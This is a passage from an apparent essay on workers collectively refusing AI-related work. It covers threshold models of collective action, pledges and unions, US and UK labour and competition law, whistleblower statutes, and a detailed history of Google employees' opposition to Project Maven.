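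The argument that "someone else will do it" is strongest for one person in a large labour market. It is weaker when that "someone else" is mostly the refuser's own colleagues, who may each be giving the same excuse. An agreement to refuse removes the excuse only among those who join, and an agreement among programmers at one company does not bind programmers elsewhere.

### Why people wait for one another

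Many people who would refuse as part of a large group will not refuse alone, because an employer can dismiss one person much more easily than half a department. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in.

Suppose ten engineers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of colleagues who must refuse before that engineer will. The first engineer refuses without waiting for anyone, which is enough for the second, and so on until all ten have refused. If the second engineer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would refuse, because everyone else would need at least two others to go first. A small turnout is therefore weak evidence that colleagues do not care, since a group with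 almost identical views could have refused unanimously.

The example also shows why employers can gain so much by punishing organisers. If the company dismisses the engineer whose threshold is 0, nobody starts the refusal. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, point out that individuals often bear the consequences of organising an action that many people joined. They cite the retaliation that Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton faced at Google after criticising the company in public.

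The technology workers whom Sum and colleagues interviewed described thresholds without using the word. One felt more comfortable supporting a union after seeing colleagues support it on Slack, the company's messaging system. Another said that repeated layoffs made people afraid of being laid off next. Workers on visas tied to their employer had to be especially careful, since losing the job could mean leaving the country. After learning of union activity, managers at one company shut Slack down for several weeks, which also stopped people from seeing how many others agreed with them.

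### Pledges, unions and professional bodies

A conditional pledge is a promise to refuse that binds only once a stated number of others have made it. It lets people commit without going first. In the second group of engineers, a pledge that took effect at three signatures would attract the engineer with a threshold of 0 and the two with thresholds of 2, since each could count on two others to refuse. Once those three refused, the engineer with a threshold of 3 would join, and the rest would follow.

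Organisers do not know their colleagues' thresholds, so they have to guess how many signatures should trigger the pledge. The delay model gives them a minimum. In the project of 100 people, a pledge that took effect at 15 signatures would expose the signatories to dismissal without delaying the project, which can lose 20 people and carry on. If the number is too high, the pledge may never take effect. It helps to have someone outside the company keep the names secret until enough people have signed. The pledge should also state exactly which work the signatories will refuse and when the offer lapses.

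Some pledges are unconditional. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) mentions students who pledged to withhold their labour in a campaign over US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Students can make such a promise more easily than employees because they have no job to lose yet. Even signatories to a conditional pledge may back out once managers start calling them in one at a time.

A union gives the group a more durable structure. It also works somewhat like a conditional pledge, because American law usually requires a majority vote before a union can bargain for a workplace, so early supporters do not have to confront the employer alone. In London, an organiser at Meta told Bansal that staff needed 500 sign-ups to gain union recognition.

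A union can win recognition and still be far from a contract. Half of the bargaining units that formed in California in 2024 had no first contract by spring 2026, according to UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2025* (2026). A group that wants to stop a system due to launch in three months cannot wait that long.

One union in Sum and colleagues' study dissolved after the company offered every employee money to leave and most accepted. In Hirschman's terms, the company had made exit attractive enough to end voice. Organisers of another campaign had not involved colleagues abroad, whom American law keeps out of the bargaining unit. Management then portrayed the union as hostile to foreign staff, and the union lost the vote.

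Unlike a union at one company, a professional body can reach the people whom the employer would try to hire as replacements. When the anaesthesiologists' society advised its members not to take part in executions, it reached nearly everyone Missouri might have asked. In the delay model, a professional body mainly lowers h, the rate at which the employer can replace staff who refuse, while a union mainly raises r, the share who refuse. Programmers have no professional body with comparable authority over who may work, so they depend mostly on raising r.

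### What the data on technology workers show

The main record of technology workers' protests is an archive kept by Collective Action in Tech, a community of workers in the industry. To build it, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched a news database for words such as "petition" or "strike" near words such as "employee" or "worker". They added cases from organisers, reporters and the public. They counted an action if at least two current or recent technology workers took part and the cause mattered to people outside the company.

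The archive held more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, of which 25 involved AI. Ten of the 25 opposed particular corporate contracts, and 19 were open letters or included one. The largest letter, which opposed Google's work on Project Maven, had about 5,000 signatures.

Only two of the 25 cases clearly involved people refusing particular work because of how it would be used. One was the KAIST boycott. In the other, nine influential engineers at Google refused in June 2018 to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. The list also includes strikes by food delivery drivers in China, but those were over pay and how the apps calculated distances.

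People who designed AI systems mostly objected to how others would use their work, while people who labelled data or took instructions from an algorithm mostly objected to harm they suffered themselves. Some in both groups based their arguments on what they had learned about a system by working on it.

The archive cannot show how often protest succeeds, because the list of AI cases has no systematic record of outcomes. It also favours events that English-language newspapers covered. Seven American companies account for 58% of actions in the archive. Refusals are probably more common than these figures suggest, because a team's quiet request for different work may leave no trace, unlike an open letter at Google.

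*Unlikely Organizers*, by Tan, Luka and Mazo (ILR Review), used the archive to study how protest over social issues relates to organising over pay and conditions. Sum and colleagues summarise its main result as a strong link, in which activism on social and ethical questions predicts later labour organising. Mazo's explanation to Bansal begins with the years from about 2014 to 2019, when technology workers protested mostly over matters such as immigration policy and government contracts. Employers ignored many of these protests or retaliated, and workers concluded that their interests differed from their managers'. Between 2019 and 2022, they turned more towards unions and working conditions.

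If Mazo is right, a failed protest can still leave behind people who know how to organise the next one. But the link may instead exist because some workplaces employ more politically active people, who would have taken part in both kinds of action anyway.

Abdalla's more recent study covers only Google and Microsoft, but it includes actions by individuals as well as groups. It identified 153 actions from 11,859 newspaper articles published up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%, and lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was the working environment, including pay and employment status, at 28%. Pro-Palestinian and anti-war causes together accounted for 14%.

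Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that companies' crackdowns may have discouraged workers, or that newspapers may have chosen to cover fewer protests. The study also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 types of action. They tended to rate riskier actions as having more impact, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match). Only five people completed all the comparisons, and they were giving opinions rather than measuring results. Even so, their ratings may help explain why petitions are so much more common than refusals.

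Petitions became prominent again in 2026. More than 1,600 Meta employees signed one against a programme that recorded their computer use, including keystrokes and mouse movements, to train AI models. Meta kept the programme but agreed to let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

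## Checking the ground: professional duty, legal protection and the charge of self-interest

People who sign a petition usually keep doing their jobs, so they take less legal risk than people who refuse work. Before a group refuses, it should find out whether its professional code supports the refusal and whether employment law protects those who take part. Professionals who run their own practices must also check whether competition law allows them to agree to refuse work together.

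### What professional codes require and permit

The engineers' code comes closest among the main American codes to requiring refusal. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. If an employer overrules a member's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the member must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. If the employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the member must also withdraw from the project. But engineers have few agreed standards for what a large AI model may do, so an objector would often have to rely on the general duty to the public rather than the duty to withdraw.

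The 2015 edition of the American Nurses Association's code permits conscientious objection, but not refusals based on prejudice or convenience. A nurse who objects must tell the appropriate authority and may withdraw only when someone else can care for the patient. The code also treats technology as an aid to nurses' judgement and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when a system fails. A nurse who thinks an automated alert is wrong therefore has a professional reason not to follow it.

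The principles of the American Medical Association (AMA) leave doctors free, except in emergencies, to choose whom they serve and where they practise, but its opinion on political action advises against strikes as a bargaining tactic because they can delay care. The opinion allows doctors, in rare circumstances, to briefly limit their availability to draw attention to changes that patients need. It warns that some collective action may break competition law. Doctors who refused to let software draft their notes would still be treating patients, so the objection to strikes would apply less to them than to doctors who closed their clinics.

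Lawyers have clearer rules about when to leave a client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, lawyers must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the rules. They may withdraw if a client insists on doing something the lawyer finds repugnant, though a court can order them to stay. These rules mainly concern duties to clients and courts, and they barely cover a lawyer who thinks a client's lawful AI product will harm strangers.

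In computing, the Association for Computing Machinery also has a code, which tells members to avoid harm and report signs of risk. But the association can only expel those who ignore it, and they can go on working as programmers. Apart from the AMA's advice on strikes, these codes mostly cover one professional's decisions about one patient, client or project, and seldom give guidance on when a whole group should refuse.

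### Pierce v. Ortho: when a code protects a job

A duty to refuse is of limited use to professionals who can be fired for following it. In most of the United States, employers can dismiss people for almost any reason unless a contract or statute forbids it. Many state courts make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, and in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980) the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered whether professional ethics could support that exception.

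Grace Pierce was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid form of the diarrhoea drug loperamide for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and an alternative with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Apparently on instructions from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original formula. Pierce objected that continuing the work would break her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project in May 1975, and she resigned in June, believing that the company was demoting her. The court assumed, in her favour, that she had lost her job because of the dispute.

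The court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". Statutes, regulations and court decisions can supply such a mandate. A professional code sometimes can too, but probably not if it serves only the profession's interests.

Pierce lost anyway, without a trial. The judges found the oath too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho could not test the drug on people without going through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so nobody was at risk when she stopped work. She had also called saccharin controversial rather than dangerous, and accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court said that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued.

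Justice Pashman, dissenting, agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce should have had the chance to use it. He listed several detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the AMA's guidelines, which make a doctor's participation depend on the doctor's judgement of the risk. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them.

Employees in the earlier cases that the court reviewed did better when they could point to a specific law. An X-ray technician who said she was fired for refusing to perform catheterisations could sue, because performing them would have been illegal for her. A Colorado nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime out of fear for patients could not sue, because the statute she cited contained only general principles about licensing nurses.

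An AI researcher who refuses to train a model would often be in Pierce's position, with experts disagreeing about the danger and no law against the training. Part of the court's reasoning would apply poorly to AI, because the judges relied on the FDA to keep an unsafe drug away from patients, and no American law requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a frontier model. A group would still be unwise to count on that difference. Before it stops work, it should write down the specific rule that the work would break, along with its evidence of harm. Support from colleagues and a professional body would help show that the objection is more than one person's conscience, although it would not by itself create a mandate of public policy.

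### US labour law and objections to a product

American employees who act together have another possible protection, which requires neither a licence nor a union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, reproduced in the National Labor Relations Board's (NLRB's) *Boeing complaint*, gives them the right to do so for "mutual aid or protection". The NLRB enforces the Act, which covers most private-sector employees but excludes supervisors and independent contractors. One of the NLRB's examples of protected activity is a construction crew's refusal to work in the rain near exposed electrical wires, after which the crew lost their jobs.

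The crew were protecting themselves, but people who object to how a customer will use a product are usually trying to protect someone else. The difference mattered in a recent Microsoft case. In May 2024, employees started a petition demanding that the company end its contracts to supply the Israeli government with Azure, its cloud-computing service. It also asked Microsoft to ensure the safety of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees and their allies by protecting pro-Palestinian speech and fundraising on company platforms. Months later, two employees organised a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at headquarters. Security staff told them to move to public property nearby, but they went ahead on company land, and Microsoft dismissed them.

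In July 2026, the Board's lawyers concluded that the dismissals were lawful (NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026)). The protest aimed to cut Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money, rather than to improve working conditions. The employees argued that the contracts could damage the company's reputation, then its finances and eventually their pay, but the lawyers thought this connection too remote. They added that the Act does not protect attempts to influence a company's product or managerial policy, even if those attempts also affect its finances.

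In an earlier and more generous decision, the 2024 Home Depot case, the Board protected an employee who refused to remove a "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) message from a work apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racial discrimination at that store. Under that decision, improving working conditions must be one of a protest's objectives but need not be the main one. The Microsoft invitation mentioned no such objective and only linked to a set of campaign materials, which linked to the old petition. The Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, wants even the Home Depot decision overturned, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026).

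The Microsoft memo is not binding (OnLabor's *September 4, 2026* (2026)), but it does suggest how the General Counsel will treat similar cases. About 50 Google workers also filed a complaint in 2024, after the company fired them or put them on leave following sit-ins over an Israeli government contract (Claims Journal's *Fired Google Workers Ousted Over Israeli Contract Protests File Complaint* (2024)). A lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* said a Board appointed by a different president could take another view.

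The difficulty predates the present General Counsel. The Michigan Nurses Association once asked a hospital for its contract with Google, which was using AI to analyse patients' records and recommend changes to their care. Bouverat reported that the Board's lawyers, in a memo issued under President Biden, concluded that the hospital could withhold the contract because it had nothing to do with the nurses' terms of employment. Nurses would probably have a stronger claim if the same system increased their workload or exposed them to discipline for overriding it. They would need to raise that complaint when they acted, and it would have to be genuine. In an earlier case quoted in the Microsoft memo, a federal court said that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

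### Why refusing only some tasks is risky

Even employees with a protected complaint can lose protection by refusing only part of their job. The leading example for health workers is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003). Five therapy staff at a nursing home objected to a pay cut, an ordinary labour dispute. They refused to see patients until senior management met them, but caught up on paperwork and helped with filing while they waited. Their employer dismissed them.

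The Board sided with the therapists, treating the paperwork as preparation for a full stoppage. The court disagreed and called it a partial strike, in which employees try to keep the benefits of working while choosing which tasks to do. The judges said an employer is entitled to know whether its staff are on strike, so that it can stop paying them and look for replacements. The therapists might have been protected if they had stayed in the building and done nothing. The court suggested that staff might be able to continue some work to prevent serious harm, but nobody had shown that the filing protected patients.

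The same rule counted against nurses' aides who refused to cover an understaffed part of a nursing home, and against teaching fellows at Yale who withheld students' grades but kept writing recommendations. Repeated short strikes carry a similar risk. The Board defines an intermittent strike as "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again", and Landry (2016) argues that the Board has left the boundary unclear.

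The rule disadvantages conscientious refusers. Engineers who stop work on a weapons contract but continue their other work minimise the damage to their employer, yet they would have more protection if they all walked out over pay. OnLabor's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law* criticises the Board for asserting without explanation that people cannot refuse some duties and remain in paid employment.

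If a refusal loses legal protection, the employer can discipline or dismiss the refusers, though an employer who badly needs them may decide not to. Losing protection does not in itself make the refusal a crime.

US law also bars unions from secondary boycotts, which put pressure on a neutral business in order to influence somebody else. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo, although their union had no dispute with the companies that shipped it. In *Longshoremen v. Allied International* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott and that the union's political motive did not excuse it. A technology union could face the same objection if it called on members at a supplier to stop serving a particular customer.

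A contract can give staff the right to decline certain projects, which the statute does not. Staff would then not need to call a refusal a strike. Employers can agree to such a clause, but OnLabor's *Organizing for Morality in High Tech* casts doubt on whether American law obliges them to negotiate over one.

### UK law: trade disputes and recognition

In the United Kingdom, workers who refuse part of their duties usually break their contracts, and a union that organises them could be liable for the employer's losses. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects the union if it is pursuing a trade dispute and has held a proper ballot and given notice. Workers who take part in such action are also protected from dismissal. British law can therefore protect partial strikes, which American law generally does not, but workers who refuse even one task can lose all their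 pay. In the late 1980s, a housing officer at Tower Hamlets council in London refused to answer councillors' enquiries as part of industrial action but did the rest of his job. The Court of Appeal held that the council owed him nothing for those weeks because it had told him it would not accept partial work.

A trade dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and must relate wholly or mainly to subjects listed in the Act. These include terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, and discipline. Three cases show where a refusal over AI might fall:

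- In 1977, broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.
- In 1983, telecommunications engineers refused to connect a new private company, Mercury, to British Telecom's network. The Court of Appeal thought they were mainly fighting the government's policy of opening the industry to competition, rather than protecting their jobs.
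- In 2003, the House of Lords decided that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil did have a trade dispute, because they objected to an instruction about their own work.

British engineers who object to assignment to a military AI project would thus be in a better position than engineers who demand that their employer cancel the contract. Lord Denning's suggestion may offer less than it seems to, since a House of Lords judge later warned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into a trade dispute by asking for a matching contract term. The 1992 Act's definition of workers also includes some NHS practitioners who run their own practices, which matters for the family doctors who took action in 2026.

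A union with enough support can obtain recognition through a statutory procedure even if the employer objects, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's union organisers want a right to refuse projects, which management would therefore have to grant voluntarily. A recognised union could still ballot for industrial action on other subjects if they qualified as a trade dispute.

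### Competition law and independent professionals

American competition law largely exempts employees, such as hospital nurses, who organise over their working conditions. But a dentist with a private practice is a business competing with other dentists. When dentists agree to withhold something their customers want, they may break the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Three cases decided between 1978 and 1990 show that courts may give little weight to a good cause.

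The engineers' society whose code appears at the start of this section once banned its members from competing on price. An engineer could not discuss fees until the client had chosen a firm, and had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that courts must ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and that only Congress can decide that an industry is better off without competition. An engineer acting independently could still decline to negotiate on price. The injunction even forbade the society to state that competitive bidding was unethical. Justice Blackmun worried that part of the majority's reasoning left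 too little "elbowroom" for the professions (Vile, "National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States", 2009).

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is closer to a refusal to supply data. In the 1970s, insurers asked dentists for patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. Members of the Indiana Dental Association, to which about 85% of the state's dentists belonged, signed a pledge not to send them. The association later backed away for fear of competition law, and some of its members formed a smaller federation to continue the refusal, calling it a union in the hope of avoiding liability. The federation had fewer than 100 members but included nearly every dental specialist around the town of Anderson.

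The dentists said that X-rays alone were a poor basis for judging treatment, and that insurers might refuse to pay for care patients needed. The Court answered that customers were entitled to decide what information they wanted. The dentists also had no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed anyone. Even if the insurers had been breaking state law, that would not have entitled competitors to act together to stop them. A speech in which one of the federation's founders had said, "The name of the game is money," further weakened the dentists' case.

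That case does not make every joint refusal to share records illegal, because the Court examined the agreement's effects instead of condemning all such boycotts automatically. Its reasoning also relied on patients and insurers wanting the X-rays sent. If patients did not want an AI company to have their records, doctors who withheld them might be giving their customers what they asked for. No court has settled that argument, and independent doctors would take a risk by relying on it.

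In the third case, lawyers refused to work for the government until it paid them more. About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C. handled most of the criminal cases in which the court appointed a lawyer for a poor defendant. They earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983, about 90% of them stopped taking new cases. Within ten days, officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the fee to $35 an hour, in or out of court.

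The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, then took action against the lawyers' association. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that the increase had improved poor defendants' representation. It still held that the boycott was price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its benefits. The lawyers compared themselves to Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants the Court had protected. The Court replied that the Mississippi boycotters had sought equal treatment and "no special advantage for themselves", while the lawyers wanted higher fees.

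Independent professionals who refuse to work with an AI system and demand no money would therefore have a better argument than the trial lawyers had. That argument would be weaker if the system competed with their services, because keeping it out would protect their fees. They can lobby, publish evidence and explain their objections in public, all of which the Court said the trial lawyers were free to do. Each can also decide alone not to take part. The legal risk arises when competitors agree to refuse together, so they should take legal advice before circulating a pledge.

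### What whistleblower law adds

Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose wrongdoing or danger, but most give little direct help to people who stop work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to frontier labs. It bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

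These protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many of the engineers who train models. They also do not give anyone a right to refuse an assignment.

An older California statute can help there, because section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who refused to write such a statement would therefore have a strong claim, but one who refused to train a lawful model because it seemed too dangerous would not.

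Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors in every state who report AI-related breaches of federal law or serious dangers to public safety, health or national security. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. As of late 2026 it appears not to have passed, so it probably protects no one yet. Even if it becomes law, a group refusing work would probably also need to report a breach or danger to be protected, and would still need another legal basis for the refusal itself.

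### Do refusers overrule the public?

Suppose an elected government decides, after open debate, to buy an AI system for its army or health service. Voters can remove that government but not the engineers or doctors who refuse to cooperate. This objection is stronger if the refusers hold licences, because the public gave them the exclusive right to do certain work and they would be using it to block a decision made on the public's behalf. Nobody could limit the method to good causes either, since doctors who can jointly withhold records from an AI company could also jointly refuse to give vaccines. In the trial lawyers' case, the Supreme Court warned that excusing sincere boycotts would let government contractors ignore competition law "on the basis of their own theory of the government's obligations".

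One reply is that elected governments do not make most decisions about AI. A company chooses which model to release, and a hospital's managers choose which software to install. Staff who resist such decisions are not overruling voters, though they may be overruling their employer.

Another reply distinguishes declining to take part from stopping everyone else. The physicists who pledged to refuse missile-defence money gave up their own grants, and Congress went on funding the programme. This reply works well for them because their refusal had little effect. It is much weaker for people who control a necessary step, since their refusal can work as a veto.

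Licensed professionals have a better answer in that situation. Their licences bind them to a code, so a professional who refuses an order that would break it is doing what the law expects. This answer covers only work that the code forbids, so a doctor who simply opposes the government's health policy could not use it.

Legislatures can also usually overrule refusers. When doctors' refusals held up executions, Missouri and North Carolina changed their rules. Refusers who accept such decisions have delayed the government and made it act openly, but they have not taken over its powers. A delay can still hurt people, as it could have hurt defendants waiting for lawyers in Washington. The legitimacy objection seems to justify limiting what refusers demand and how long they hold out, but not banning refusal.

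The charge of self-interest needs separate treatment, because almost any profession that AI might replace has a financial reason to call it unsafe. That reason does not make the profession wrong. Nurses who want more staff on a ward may be protecting both their jobs and their patients. Outsiders cannot see motives, but they can look at what a group asks for and what it gives up:

| Question | Points towards public interest | Points towards self-interest |
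|---|---|---|
| What would end the refusal? | A safer system or a limit on its use | Higher fees or a guarantee of work |
| Who bears the cost? | Mostly the refusers | Mostly patients, clients or customers |
| What evidence does the group offer? | Specific harms that outsiders can check | General warnings about quality |
| What do the people it claims to protect want? | They share the objection | They want the service it is withholding |
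| Would it accept a system that passed independent tests? | Yes, and it says which tests | No, however well the system performed |

The Indiana dentists do badly on nearly every question. They offered no examples of injured patients, the insurers bore the extra cost, and one of their leaders had called the dispute an economic war. The two anaesthesiologists in California do well because they asked for no money and withdrew only from a task their profession's ethics forbade.

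The trial lawyers are harder to classify. Their clients probably benefited, and the city's own officials came to support a fee increase. But the lawyers went back to work once they got a pay rise, without asking for smaller caseloads or anything else that would have directly helped the people they defended.

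## Refusing to build: Project Maven and its successors, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Google employees who opposed Project Maven asked the company to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone video. Less than three months after the first press report on the work, Google said it would leave the project. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and in 2026 the system that grew out of Maven helped American forces choose targets in a war with Iran.

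### What Google was building

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Software would mark vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, and analysts could use it to follow people as they came and went. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed Google's involvement. Google told them that it was supplying open-source machine-learning tools for use on unclassified data, that a human would review whatever the software flagged, and that the work was "for non-offensive uses only".

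Opponents inside the company thought this description misleading. In an interview published by Collective Action in Tech, an organiser using the pseudonym Kim said Google was to build a surveillance system that gave analysts live information on people, vehicles and buildings, in an interface like Google Earth. Much of the disagreement was about where an attack begins, since software that finds a truck in a video does not fire at it but may lead someone else to do so.

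Special forces in Somalia found Maven's early software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project. Even after they began to find some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

Google had joined Maven in September 2017 for 18 months through a contractor, ECS Federal, which kept Google's name hidden. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the deal was worth only $9 million. Internal emails gave larger figures, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, wrote that Google would get $15 million over the 18 months and that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept read the second figure as Google's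 expected revenue, though Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. Black also linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, for which the Pentagon was about to offer JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion.

### How the opposition grew

Kim says people in several teams objected as soon as Google signed. They complained to Greene and through official channels, but the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns. Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about the contract until February 2018, when the objectors' questions began to spread on internal message boards.

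The objectors then wrote an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). About 100 people signed on the first night and 1,000 within the next day. At a company-wide meeting, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask was their voice. Several hundred more people signed that day.

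The total passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff, and one count put it above 4,600. Colleagues could see the number rising, which probably encouraged people who were willing to join only after many others had.

Kim describes a loose campaign in which small groups chose their own tasks. One group tracked resignations. Another submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them to the top. A third posted so many jokes on Google's internal meme site that managers started using the jokes to measure discontent. More than 700 people joined an online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, according to *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), a Reuters report carried by Firstpost. Managers responded with more meetings, including three two-hour sessions open to the whole company.

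More than 700 academics signed a letter supporting the employees, including Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page as a doctoral student. Kim thought this support gave the campaign credibility it could not have gained on its own.

At least a dozen people resigned, some over the ethics of the work and others over how managers had treated the objectors. But few of those who signed the letter worked on Maven, and most continued in their usual jobs. Their letter was a petition, with an implied threat that more of them might leave.

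### The nine engineers who refused

Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division did refuse to build a security feature called an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) revealed the refusal that June. Government agencies wanted the feature for sensitive data, and Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which already had approval to hold such data.

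After hearing the objections, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone the feature, according to one person present during the dispute. Another said the engineers had only reduced its scope. According to the longer copy of the report in Gulf Times, the feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have found other engineers. The nine engineers had almost no leverage if we count only the delay they could cause.

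The refusal by the "Group of Nine", as colleagues called them, seems to have mattered mainly as an example. Current and former employees, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg that the nine had set off the larger protests. These employees may have admired the nine, so their account is suggestive but not conclusive.

The refusal may also have had a commercial effect. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new ethical principles, and it disliked the plan to choose a single winner, according to Fortune (2018). Google also said parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. An air gap would have helped it get them, although Google was already well behind its rivals.

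### Google's decision and its new principles

On 1 June 2018, Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as quoted in Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Companies rarely admit that protest changed their minds, so her remark is unusually good evidence that it did. The decision surprised the organisers, some of whom were growing discouraged.

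Google kept working on Maven for the remaining nine months of the contract. It did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts, as The Intercept noted on the day.

A week later, Pichai published a set of AI Principles. According to SecurityWeek, Google would not use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than employees had asked for in their letter, because Google would decide which projects broke the rules and could change the rules at any time.

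The refusal had a limited effect. In March 2019, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. The Intercept reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

### Who did the work instead

According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google left the project, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work.

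Press accounts have named various successors to Google. The Intercept (2019) linked the project to Anduril, a defence start-up, while Carnevale named Microsoft and Amazon in *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018, Microsoft and Amazon took over*. Contract records support part of this. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, found that Amazon and Microsoft had received at least $50 million for Maven. But according to Black's emails, Amazon was already handling some Maven computing in 2017, and Kraus counts Microsoft among the early participants. ECS Federal was the main support contractor before and after Google left, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*. Google was much easier to replace because the Pentagon had never depended on it alone.

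Palantir, a data-analysis company, gained the most in the long run. In 2018, it began building the platform that became the Maven Smart System, which let soldiers see Maven's detections alongside other intelligence. By 2022, American officers were using it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day.

Maven now does much more than label video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that an operator can select a target the AI has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same software. In exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people matched an Iraq war team of more than 2,000. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Pentagon officials told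 Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran.

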